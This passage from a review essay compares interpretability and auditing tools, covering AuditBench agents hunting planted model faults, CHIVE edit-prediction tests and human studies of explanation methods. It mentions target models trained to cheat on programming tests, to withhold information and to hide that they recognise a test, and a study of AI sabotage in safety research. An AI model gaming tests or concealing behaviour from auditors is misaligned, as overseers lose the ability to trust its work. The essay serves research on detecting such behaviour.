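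Other tools distracted the agent, including one that gave it summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had held with the target. Agents that read these summaries questioned the target themselves only about a third as often, and many of their questions followed up on ideas from the summaries. They became better at finding the models that agree with users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at finding those that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Overall success fell to 30.9%. Success was even lower, at 22.3%, with a tool meant to make the target more honest, because it often made the target confess to faults it didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

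The agent sometimes also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for the cheating. Another target becomes wildly peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

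That last cause partly explains why a test without a user can make a tool look much more useful than it is. A judge who already knows that the target cheats on tests will recognise the programming feature as relevant, but an auditor first has to think of cheating among everything that could be wrong with a model.

All three failures are due as much to Claude Haiku 4.5 as to the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow with more capable agents. A stronger investigator might use the plain tools properly, which would shrink the advantage of the elaborate versions. The uplift measured in such a test is specific to the combination of tool, agent and instructions.

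### Predicting the effect of an edit

Tools that find planted behaviours, like those in AuditBench, may not be able to explain ordinary ones. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary models, mostly in their replies to real users' prompts. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways to find what causes the behaviour. The results of these edits supply the ground truth, so researchers don't need to plant any behaviours.

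One case began with a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction (at least 0 and below 1) by max, rounds down, and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B usually claimed that the results would run from 2 to 9.

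The investigating agent suspected that the parameter names had misled Gemma, since "max" suggests an upper limit. It renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else in the code. Gemma had made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses (87%) to the original prompt, but did so in only 1 of 30 (3%) with the new names. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

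CHIVE turns each edit into a claim, in this case that renaming the parameters would change the frequency of the mistake by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded claims in between so that chance variation among 30 responses would rarely determine the answer. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigating agent thought worth trying.

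After further filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained. The investigations needed for a set of this size cost about $3,300 in model fees, close to the total paid to participants in the first apartment-price experiment. Other researchers can reuse the claims to test new tools.

A second agent, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true without being able to try the edit. This is counterfactual simulation with an agent in place of a person. The score is again the probability that the predictor ranks a true claim above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. Karvonen and colleagues compared a predictor that had only the conversation with predictors that also had one of three tools, which they could call up to five times.

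The first tool was a sparse autoencoder. The second, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, turns those numbers into a written description. Karvonen and colleagues chose them because all three had been useful in earlier auditing games, although sparse autoencoders had done little in AuditBench. These were the scores on Gemma for predictors running on three different models:

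| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for claims about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more or fewer tool calls made no real difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better instructions and settings, without success. Some of the team had helped develop the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result.

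### Why tools that found planted behaviours did not help here

The predictors did read the tools' output, and it sometimes improved their predictions. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its advice if the prompt stressed that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was representing MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly inferred that the reminder would have no effect.

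In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. The predictor without the tool identified where the name came from.

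The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The natural-language autoencoder tended to make the predictor expect no effect from an edit. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit did nothing, but fell from 73% to 63% on claims where it had an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their output rarely connects a cause with its effect. In the randomNum case, a useful tool would indicate that the names had produced the wrong range. Showing only that the model represents both the names and a range adds nothing to what the predictor can already read in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the prediction made from the conversation alone improved the score by only 0.001.

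This also suggests why the same kinds of tools did better in auditing games. A planted behaviour tends to leave something in the model's internal state that is out of place in the conversation. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for an active concept that nobody has mentioned. When an ordinary model misreads a function, the cause is already in the text, but it is hard to recognise as the cause.

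Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without the tool's output and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and usually much more often. This result is relevant because defenders of these tools could say that they are for coming up with explanations, and that experiments should be used to choose between them.

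Four cases is a small sample, and the description made the task easier by telling the models which behaviour to explain. AuditBench's investigator had to discover that there was a behaviour to explain, and a list of suspicious features occasionally enabled it to succeed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning for unknown problems is a real use of these tools, but CHIVE does not test it.

CHIVE also excludes all tools that intervene on the model, such as activation patching and steering, because a predictor that could change the model's internal state could come close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. The findings therefore apply to three tools that only read a model's internal state. The highest achievable score is unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

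A more basic limitation is that no one needs a tool to answer CHIVE's questions, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability tools matter most where this is impossible, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on CHIVE's questions as a bad sign for harder ones like this. They are probably right, but in the harder cases the conversation contains less evidence, so a tool that reads the model's internal state could add more.

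### Agents as users and agents as stand-ins for people

An AI company might want agents to audit its models before release, a use that Sheshadri and colleagues have in mind. The agent is then the intended user, and AuditBench is a user test, though the faults to be found are artificial. The company would need to repeat the test with the agent it plans to use. The result would not need to apply to human auditors.

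If the intended user is a person, the agent is only a proxy, because it differs from a person in ways that affect uplift. It can read thousands of feature labels without tiring, and it may already know most of the information the tool provides. A program that received the apartment-price formula as a row of numbers might have avoided the information overload that probably hampered people.

How much an explanation helps depends a good deal on how well the reader can predict without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models. They saw a yes-or-no question and another model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to an altered question, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?". They did this with and without the model's written explanation of its first answer. Both groups predicted better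 with the explanation, but the weaker of two language models gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger only about 15, since it was already fairly good without help.

CHIVE's predictors were among the strongest models of their time and scored around 0.8 when given only the conversation. The results with agents do not show whether a human developer who found the conversation harder to interpret would gain something from the same tools or be misled by them more often.

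A strong agent can also ignore the explanation. If the task is to predict how a model will classify a news story, and the model is usually right, the agent can classify the story itself and assume that the model agrees. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), explanations often left the agents' predictions unchanged when the classification was easy, which is consistent with this. *ConSim* (2025) guards against the problem by hiding the category names, so that an agent has to learn what each category means from the explanations. It still presents its simulated users as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

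Some evidence suggests that agents can at least rank explanations as people do. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) reran a human study with seven language models as participants and reproduced most of its conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tried the same with 14 models and five human studies. In one of those five studies, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three dashboards to improve a model's training data, and the dashboard that combined two kinds of explanation worked best. When the language models did an adapted version of the task, the rankings from 12 of the 14 agreed with the human ranking to some degree.

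A positive correlation is weak evidence of agreement, because three dashboards can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those correlate positively with any given ranking. Only five of the 14 models showed agreement strong enough that chance variation in their own responses was unlikely to explain it. Kenny and colleagues do not want tests with AI agents to replace user studies.

None of this work involves the kind of tool that AuditBench and CHIVE examine. A search found no studies that measured how much the same auditing tool, or the same tool for reading a model's internal state, helps both people and language-model agents. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) comes closest. In that study, human and AI auditors examined records of AI safety research for sabotage. But the humans started with two audits written by an AI model, could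 run experiments to check their suspicions, and received feedback after each assignment. The purely AI auditors could not run experiments and received no feedback, and some ran on newer models than the humans could use. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the two groups' results. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers would have to test people and agents on the same cases, each with and without the tool, and compare the two gains.

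## Tests of whether people understand a tool's output

To find out whether people understand a tool's output, researchers have to test people, because AI agents don't read explanations quite as people do. The usual tests are forward and counterfactual simulation, in which participants predict a model's output. Asking participants whether an explanation was clear or satisfying is quicker, but their answers are a poor guide to what they have learned.

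### Predicting a model's output with and without explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran forward and counterfactual simulation tests with undergraduates. In one version, the model labelled movie reviews as positive or negative.

In the forward simulation test, participants first studied 16 reviews, each with its correct label and the model's label. They then predicted the model's labels for 16 or 32 new reviews, without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and predicted the model's labels for the same new reviews a second time. The uplift is their accuracy in the second round of predictions minus their accuracy in the first.

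In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw a review, its correct label, the model's label and an edited version of the review. They then predicted how the model would label the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the model's original prediction.

One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model labelled it positive. A program, whose edits are not always good English, changed the opening to "Mostly just bothers" but kept the funny moment. LIME's scores indicated that "funny" and "moment" had outweighed "sucks" in the original. Both words survived the edit, which suggested that the label would stay the same, and it did. Five of six participants predicted this correctly with LIME or one of the other explanations, up from three of six.

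Explanations were less helpful when they did not cover the edit. In another review, the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. Anchor, a method that looks for words that almost guarantee a prediction, had picked out only "bittersweet", so its explanation was no use once that word was gone. Across all the explanation methods, only seven of 13 participants realised that the label would change.

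The round without explanations is essential because people learn a lot from examples alone. Hase and Bansal's participants averaged 63% on the reviews before they saw any explanation. Other researchers use a separate group that never gets explanations. Testing the same people twice removes differences between individuals, but it also gives participants practice, since they see the examples and the test questions a second time. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but to be sure, they would have needed another group that did both rounds without explanations.

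### What people can score without understanding the model

When there are two possible answers, 50% is the right baseline for someone who knows nothing only if the model gives both answers equally often. If it answers yes on 70% of inputs, a participant could notice the pattern after a few examples and score 70% by always guessing yes. A score of 72% would then show almost no understanding, even though it is far above 50%.

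Subtracting the score without explanations from the score with them helps correct for shortcuts that participants can use in both conditions, but not for shortcuts they discover from the explanations. Someone who starts by guessing at random, then notices that nearly every explanation supports a yes answer, could gain 20 points without learning what makes the model output yes.

People can also answer the question themselves, a shortcut that strong AI agents use. Since the movie-review model was right about 81% of the time, someone who did this could score about 81%. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of positive reviews that the model got right, positive reviews it got wrong, and negative reviews of each kind. Both shortcuts then score 50%. They also chose the edits so that the model's label changed half the time. The disadvantage is that participants see a model that is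 wrong on half of the inputs, unlike the one a real user would encounter.

Their second model used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In total, 32 students took 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions. Besides LIME and Anchor, the study used the prototype method, which presented a similar training example, the decision boundary method, which edited the input step by step until the prediction changed, and a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same results divided first by type of data and then by type of test.

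| Explanation | Reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on income records (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result, so both need to be replicated. The other methods may still have some value, since the margin of error was roughly 10 points either way and could easily hide a useful gain. Some students also said they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict. Forward simulation in this form is partly a memory test, whereas a developer debugging a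 model can usually keep the explanation on the screen.

The choice of test questions can also determine whether explanations look helpful or useless. Hong and Roth asked participants to predict how GPT-4 would answer a question altered in one of seven ways. With explanations, the overall accuracy of their 28 volunteers rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a much smaller gain than the language models had. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% on questions with an added fact, but fell from 56% to 54% on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. On questions that reversed an assumption, the volunteers did worse than a coin toss both without explanations (36%) and with them (40%).

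The volunteers' comments suggest that GPT-4's explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to correctly predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. But a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem when the predictors were AI models. After they trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, and they made strong predictors less accurate.

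### Explanations that give away the answer

If a participant has to predict a model's label for a review and sees the explanation "positive, because it praises the acting", they will predict correctly just by copying the label from the explanation. Researchers call this answer leakage, and it can make a useless explanation score well.

In forward simulation, Hase and Bansal never explained the model's output for the reviews that participants had to predict. They identified three earlier studies in which participants predicted outputs for the same items that had been explained to them. Some later tests have the same weakness. In *InterroLang* (2023), six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, guessed a model's label for an input after seeing explanations of that prediction.

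Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to measure leakage and correct for it. They studied written explanations of models' answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life and of models' judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. A predictor tried to work out each of the model's answers from the question alone, the explanation alone, and both together. They counted an explanation as leaking if the predictor could work out the answer from it alone.

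They then separated the leaking explanations from the rest. Within each group, they calculated the gain, which is accuracy with both the question and the explanation minus accuracy with the question alone. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 are misleading and lower it from 60% to 50%. The ordinary uplift is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × (−10) = 18 points. The adjusted score is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points, because it gives the two groups equal weight regardless of their size.

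The correction made a large difference. On the everyday questions, the predictor got 92.3% of its answers right with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. After the correction, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones scored 14.7.

An explanation can leak the answer without being faulty, because it is hard to justify a choice without indicating what it was. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for the everyday questions leaked, as did about 97% of those for the sentence pairs. Their correction for leakage is incomplete, since half of the adjusted score still comes from explanations that give the answer away.

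A language model made most of the predictions. Three of the researchers did the same task by hand for 600 examples. Their judgments agreed moderately well with the language model's about which explanations leaked (rank correlation 0.53) but less well about which ones helped (0.29). Testing on new inputs is simpler and probably safer where the explanations allow it.

### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

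A person supervising a model can often see its output, so they need to judge whether it is right rather than predict it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of image classifiers help people make this judgment. It included 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all.

The researchers tested four methods. GradCAM produces a heat map for an ordinary classifier, while BagNet is a classifier that makes its decision by adding up the values in its own heat maps. ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with small patches from its training images, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

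In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. These are the results for the birds:

| Method | Judged right when the model was right | Judged right when the model was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
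| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations tend to win people's trust even when the model is wrong. That conclusion seems too strong, because no group did the task without explanations. Kim and colleagues sensibly left out such a group, because a photograph with no species names and no explanation would give participants nothing to go on. But without that comparison, we can't tell whether the explanations made people more trusting or whether they would have trusted the model anyway. The last column does not depend on the comparison, and it shows that GradCAM and ProtoTree barely helped participants distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

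The other task was harder to pass just by being trusting. Participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. With GradCAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's own prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. With BagNet, they scored 45.6% and 32.0%. The pattern was similar for photographs of everyday objects. The explanations therefore worked best when the prediction was right and a user could simply have accepted it.

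People can follow every step of an explanation and still be unable to use it. Participants in a test of ProtoTree answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. But when they had to look for a step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's reasoning, they judged only 52.8% of its predictions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The problem was probably the comparisons at each step, since participants' ratings of how similar two image patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's similarity scores.

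Kim and colleagues gave participants much easier explanations than the originals. ProtoTree can take up to ten steps to reach a decision, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants judged only the last two steps.

### Finding out which attributes a model uses

A developer or auditor may want to know whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the background of a photograph. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could find this out, using computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Both are made of blocks and differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. Participants had no prior knowledge of the animals to use, and generating the pictures by computer let the researchers control every attribute.

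The researchers trained a classifier on pictures in which Stretchies also tended to be redder and to have rounder blocks. Then they changed one attribute at a time to find out what the classifier had learned. Changing the legs reversed its prediction in 41.7% of pictures, changing the colour in 7.1%, and changing the shape of the blocks in 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6% of predictions, but in no consistent direction. They therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

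After watching training videos and passing comprehension tests, 240 people with degrees used one of three kinds of explanation to decide whether each of the five attributes was relevant. The first group saw the simplest kind, a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured Peeky or Stretchy. The grid is a fair baseline because anyone who can run a model can make one without an interpretability tool. The second group saw counterfactuals, rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changes until the classifier's prediction flips. The third group saw concepts, sets of pictures with highlighted regions that a program had found to be related to the prediction.

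The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept:

| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of predictions | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The concept group did much worse than the grid group, and worse than random guessing. Calling everything relevant would have scored 60%. About four in five people in the concept group wrongly thought that the background mattered. A highlighted region can indicate which part of the image the classifier is using, but if it covers the whole animal, it can't show whether the colour, the shape or the posture is responsible, as one participant complained.

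The result may even overstate how useful the concepts were. Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers showed that they had badly misunderstood the task, which removed 21 of the 80 people in the concept group but only nine of the 80 in the grid group. If confusing explanations caused some of these misunderstandings, the results leave out the people they confused most.

Counterfactuals did no better overall than the grid (p = 0.44), but the two had different strengths. Counterfactuals were better at revealing that colour mattered, because participants could see the colour change within a single row. With the grid, many participants assumed that colour would separate the animals perfectly if it mattered, so they dismissed it when they saw a few blue Stretchies.

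But the counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly. Twelve people noticed this and concluded that the background was relevant. The program that generated the pictures had been accurate enough to keep the change about 15 times smaller than the change in the legs, yet people had no way of knowing how small a change they should ignore. (Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons of single attributes in advance, so they are less certain than the overall result.)

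Repeating the two studies would cost about £2,500 by their estimate, not counting software licences.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people to rate explanations is easier than running these experiments, but the ratings may not show which explanations helped. Hase and Bansal's students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed the reason for a prediction. In the counterfactual test, higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. For movie reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The students gave the combination of four methods the second-highest average rating on both kinds of data, although it did not clearly improve their predictions on either.

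Confidence is also an unreliable measure of understanding. When Hong and Roth's volunteers saw explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points. Participants in the HIVE studies rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task but lowered this to 3.5 once they learned how they had done.

People can also rate explanations highly for the wrong reasons. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of written explanations from online workers, and the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the model's answer. Ratings had little to do with whether the explanation helped someone predict that answer, after adjusting for this leakage.

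Placebo explanations provide a more direct check, since a rating that measures usefulness should be lower for them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared placebo explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information that a person can apply to new cases. Participants chose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but for fewer years.

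The researchers randomly divided 189 online participants into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age to file after each answer. One group got nothing more. Another also got a placebo explanation that repeated what they could already see, such as a sentence saying that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. The third group also got the reason, such as that this person will live a long time and so should file later to increase the monthly payment. All three groups then did ten new cases without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

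On the test, the average error was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with no explanations. The difference between the actionable and placebo groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0025), and the published figures imply that it was about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Compared with the group that got no explanations, the actionable group earned significantly higher bonuses (p = 0.036), but its lower average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

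Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations" on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the agent differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the actionable and placebo groups, so a survey alone would not have shown which explanations worked.

Actionable explanations got slightly higher ratings for helpfulness, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). A larger study might confirm it, so such ratings may still be informative. They probably reflect in part how well people thought they had done. Participants saw their errors during the test, before answering the survey, and those with smaller errors gave higher ratings for helpfulness and for the practice session.

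The same team had previously compared the three conditions using chess, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Participants practised on up to ten puzzles and then tried five more without help. A placebo said that the recommended move was the most advantageous, while an actionable explanation pointed out, for example, that the move attacked the king and rook at once with a pawn. The score for each puzzle was higher for fewer moves and less time:

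score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Average test scores were 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebos and 0.110 with none. Again, only the difference between actionable and placebo explanations was significant (p = 0.024), and none of the ratings differed significantly between groups. During practice, the placebo group had scored higher than the group with no explanations, but it lost this lead as soon as the explanations were removed. A study that measured performance only while explanations were available would not have shown this.

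The chess results are weaker evidence than the pension results. Only 70 of the 108 participants contributed to the final test scores, because the researchers removed unfinished puzzles, those that took more than five minutes and those with more than ten mistakes. Many of the removed attempts may have been careless, but someone who has learned nothing from an explanation is also likely to make many mistakes.

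In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the explanations taught a skill. The results show that test scores can detect useful content that satisfaction ratings miss, but leave open whether existing interpretability tools produce content this useful.

### Whether understanding leads to better decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, object to both ratings and proxy tasks, which are artificial exercises that stand in for the real one. Predicting a model's output is a typical proxy task. They argue that neither people's ratings nor their understanding of the model reliably predicts how much explanations help when a person and an AI system make decisions together. They recommend measuring the quality of those joint decisions instead.

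Shymanski and colleagues reply, in effect, that the right test depends on the explanation's purpose. Their explanations were meant to teach people how a system works, so a test of learning was the right measure. This seems correct for a tutoring program, but a radiographer or a developer wants to understand a model in order to do something else, and understanding may not help with that task. In the apartment-price experiment, the people who could best predict the model were no better at deciding when to follow it.

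A good score on a simulation test shows that people can extract information from an explanation and apply it to a new case, which neither a faithfulness score nor a satisfaction survey can show. A bad score is a warning but not conclusive, because the participants are usually online workers or students with a few minutes of training, and an expert might recognise something in a heat map that they would miss. Kim and colleagues say that the ideal version of their study would have given bird experts several explanation methods for a species-recognition model and observed which ones they chose to use.

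## Whether benchmark scores predict how well users do

A benchmark score should matter to a radiographer or a developer only if tools with higher scores also help people more. To check this, researchers score a set of explanations by computer and then measure how well people do their tasks with the same explanations.

### Attribution maps and the accuracy of the people using them

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether attribution maps help people judge an image classifier's labels. Each of 320 members of the public saw 30 photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds.

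The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The researchers had altered the remaining third very slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

Some participants had only the label and the confidence. Others also saw a map from GradCAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that makes the classifier most confident. Another group saw maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object in any picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs from the predicted category that were closest to the picture in the classifier's internal representation.

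The last column covers only the unaltered dog photographs that the classifier got wrong:

| Explanation | ImageNet, all | Dogs, all | Dogs, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 32.5% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% | 46.2% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

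On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. On dog images, people were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with no explanation. Most people can't tell 120 breeds apart, and these explanations made them more willing to accept the label.

That willingness helps when the classifier is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered dog photographs in their natural proportions, most of which the classifier labels correctly. The similar photographs were the best explanation there, with an estimated accuracy of 82.9%. How much an explanation helps therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, which a score computed from the explanation alone cannot account for.

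The researchers then compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for the GradCAM and extremal perturbation maps. All three scores compare a map with a box people drew around the object. The simplest, the pointing game, counts a map as correct if its most intense point is inside the box. Another, intersection over union, divides the area the map and the box share by the total area they cover.

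The highest correlation, between intersection over union and accuracy with GradCAM on ImageNet, was 0.22 (1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be no relationship). For GradCAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both sets of photographs, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, so they can't show whether maps with better scores help people catch its mistakes, which is the main reason to show someone a map.

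### Faithfulness scores and learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared the deletion test, a score intended to measure faithfulness, with forward simulation. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the answers of 723.

The workers studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without maps. They did this three times, with different pictures each time. One group never saw maps, and another saw placebo maps unrelated to the classifier.

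The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves, but had learned to use background features such as snow. The second sorted similarly shaped leaves into two plant families. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to anticipate its mistakes.

A map's usefulness score is people's accuracy after training with the map divided by their accuracy after training without maps. On images of huskies and wolves, people averaged 82.5% with GradCAM and 61.6% without maps, so GradCAM scored 1.34.

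| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than having no maps for huskies and wolves, as were saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

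The deletion scores did not predict these results. Methods with better scores were, if anything, slightly less useful, and the fox maps were not unusually unfaithful. Colin and colleagues suggest that different maps suit different tasks. GradCAM's coarse maps are good for showing that a classifier is using the snow but poor for showing that it is using the veins of a leaf.

Another measure better predicted how much the maps helped people. The researchers used a program that approximates human judgments of similarity to compare the regions that the maps highlighted in the two categories. The more alike these regions looked, the less the maps helped. Like the highlighted regions that Sixt and colleagues tested, a map can show that the classifier relies on a fox's ears but not which property of them matters. If the ears of both species look much the same, people learn little from a map that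 highlights them, even if it is faithful.

### An experiment that changed only correctness

Attribution methods differ in many ways besides faithfulness, such as how smooth or speckled their maps are, so comparing methods cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the appearance of the explanations the same and changed only how correct they were.

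The 200 participants, all with degrees, saw a jagged line on a chart and predicted whether an AI would assign it to class A or class B. Each line had 200 points of random movement, and the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to 30 of them. The random movement produced peaks and valleys that looked much like the added one, so participants needed the heat map to find it. The map showed its location but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the answer.

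The researchers set the answers by this rule instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. In the 100% group, they based the heat map on those 30 points. In the other groups, they moved the map sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it still covered the points. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then took a test on 20 lines with heat maps but no feedback. Guessing would score 50%.

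| Correctness | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
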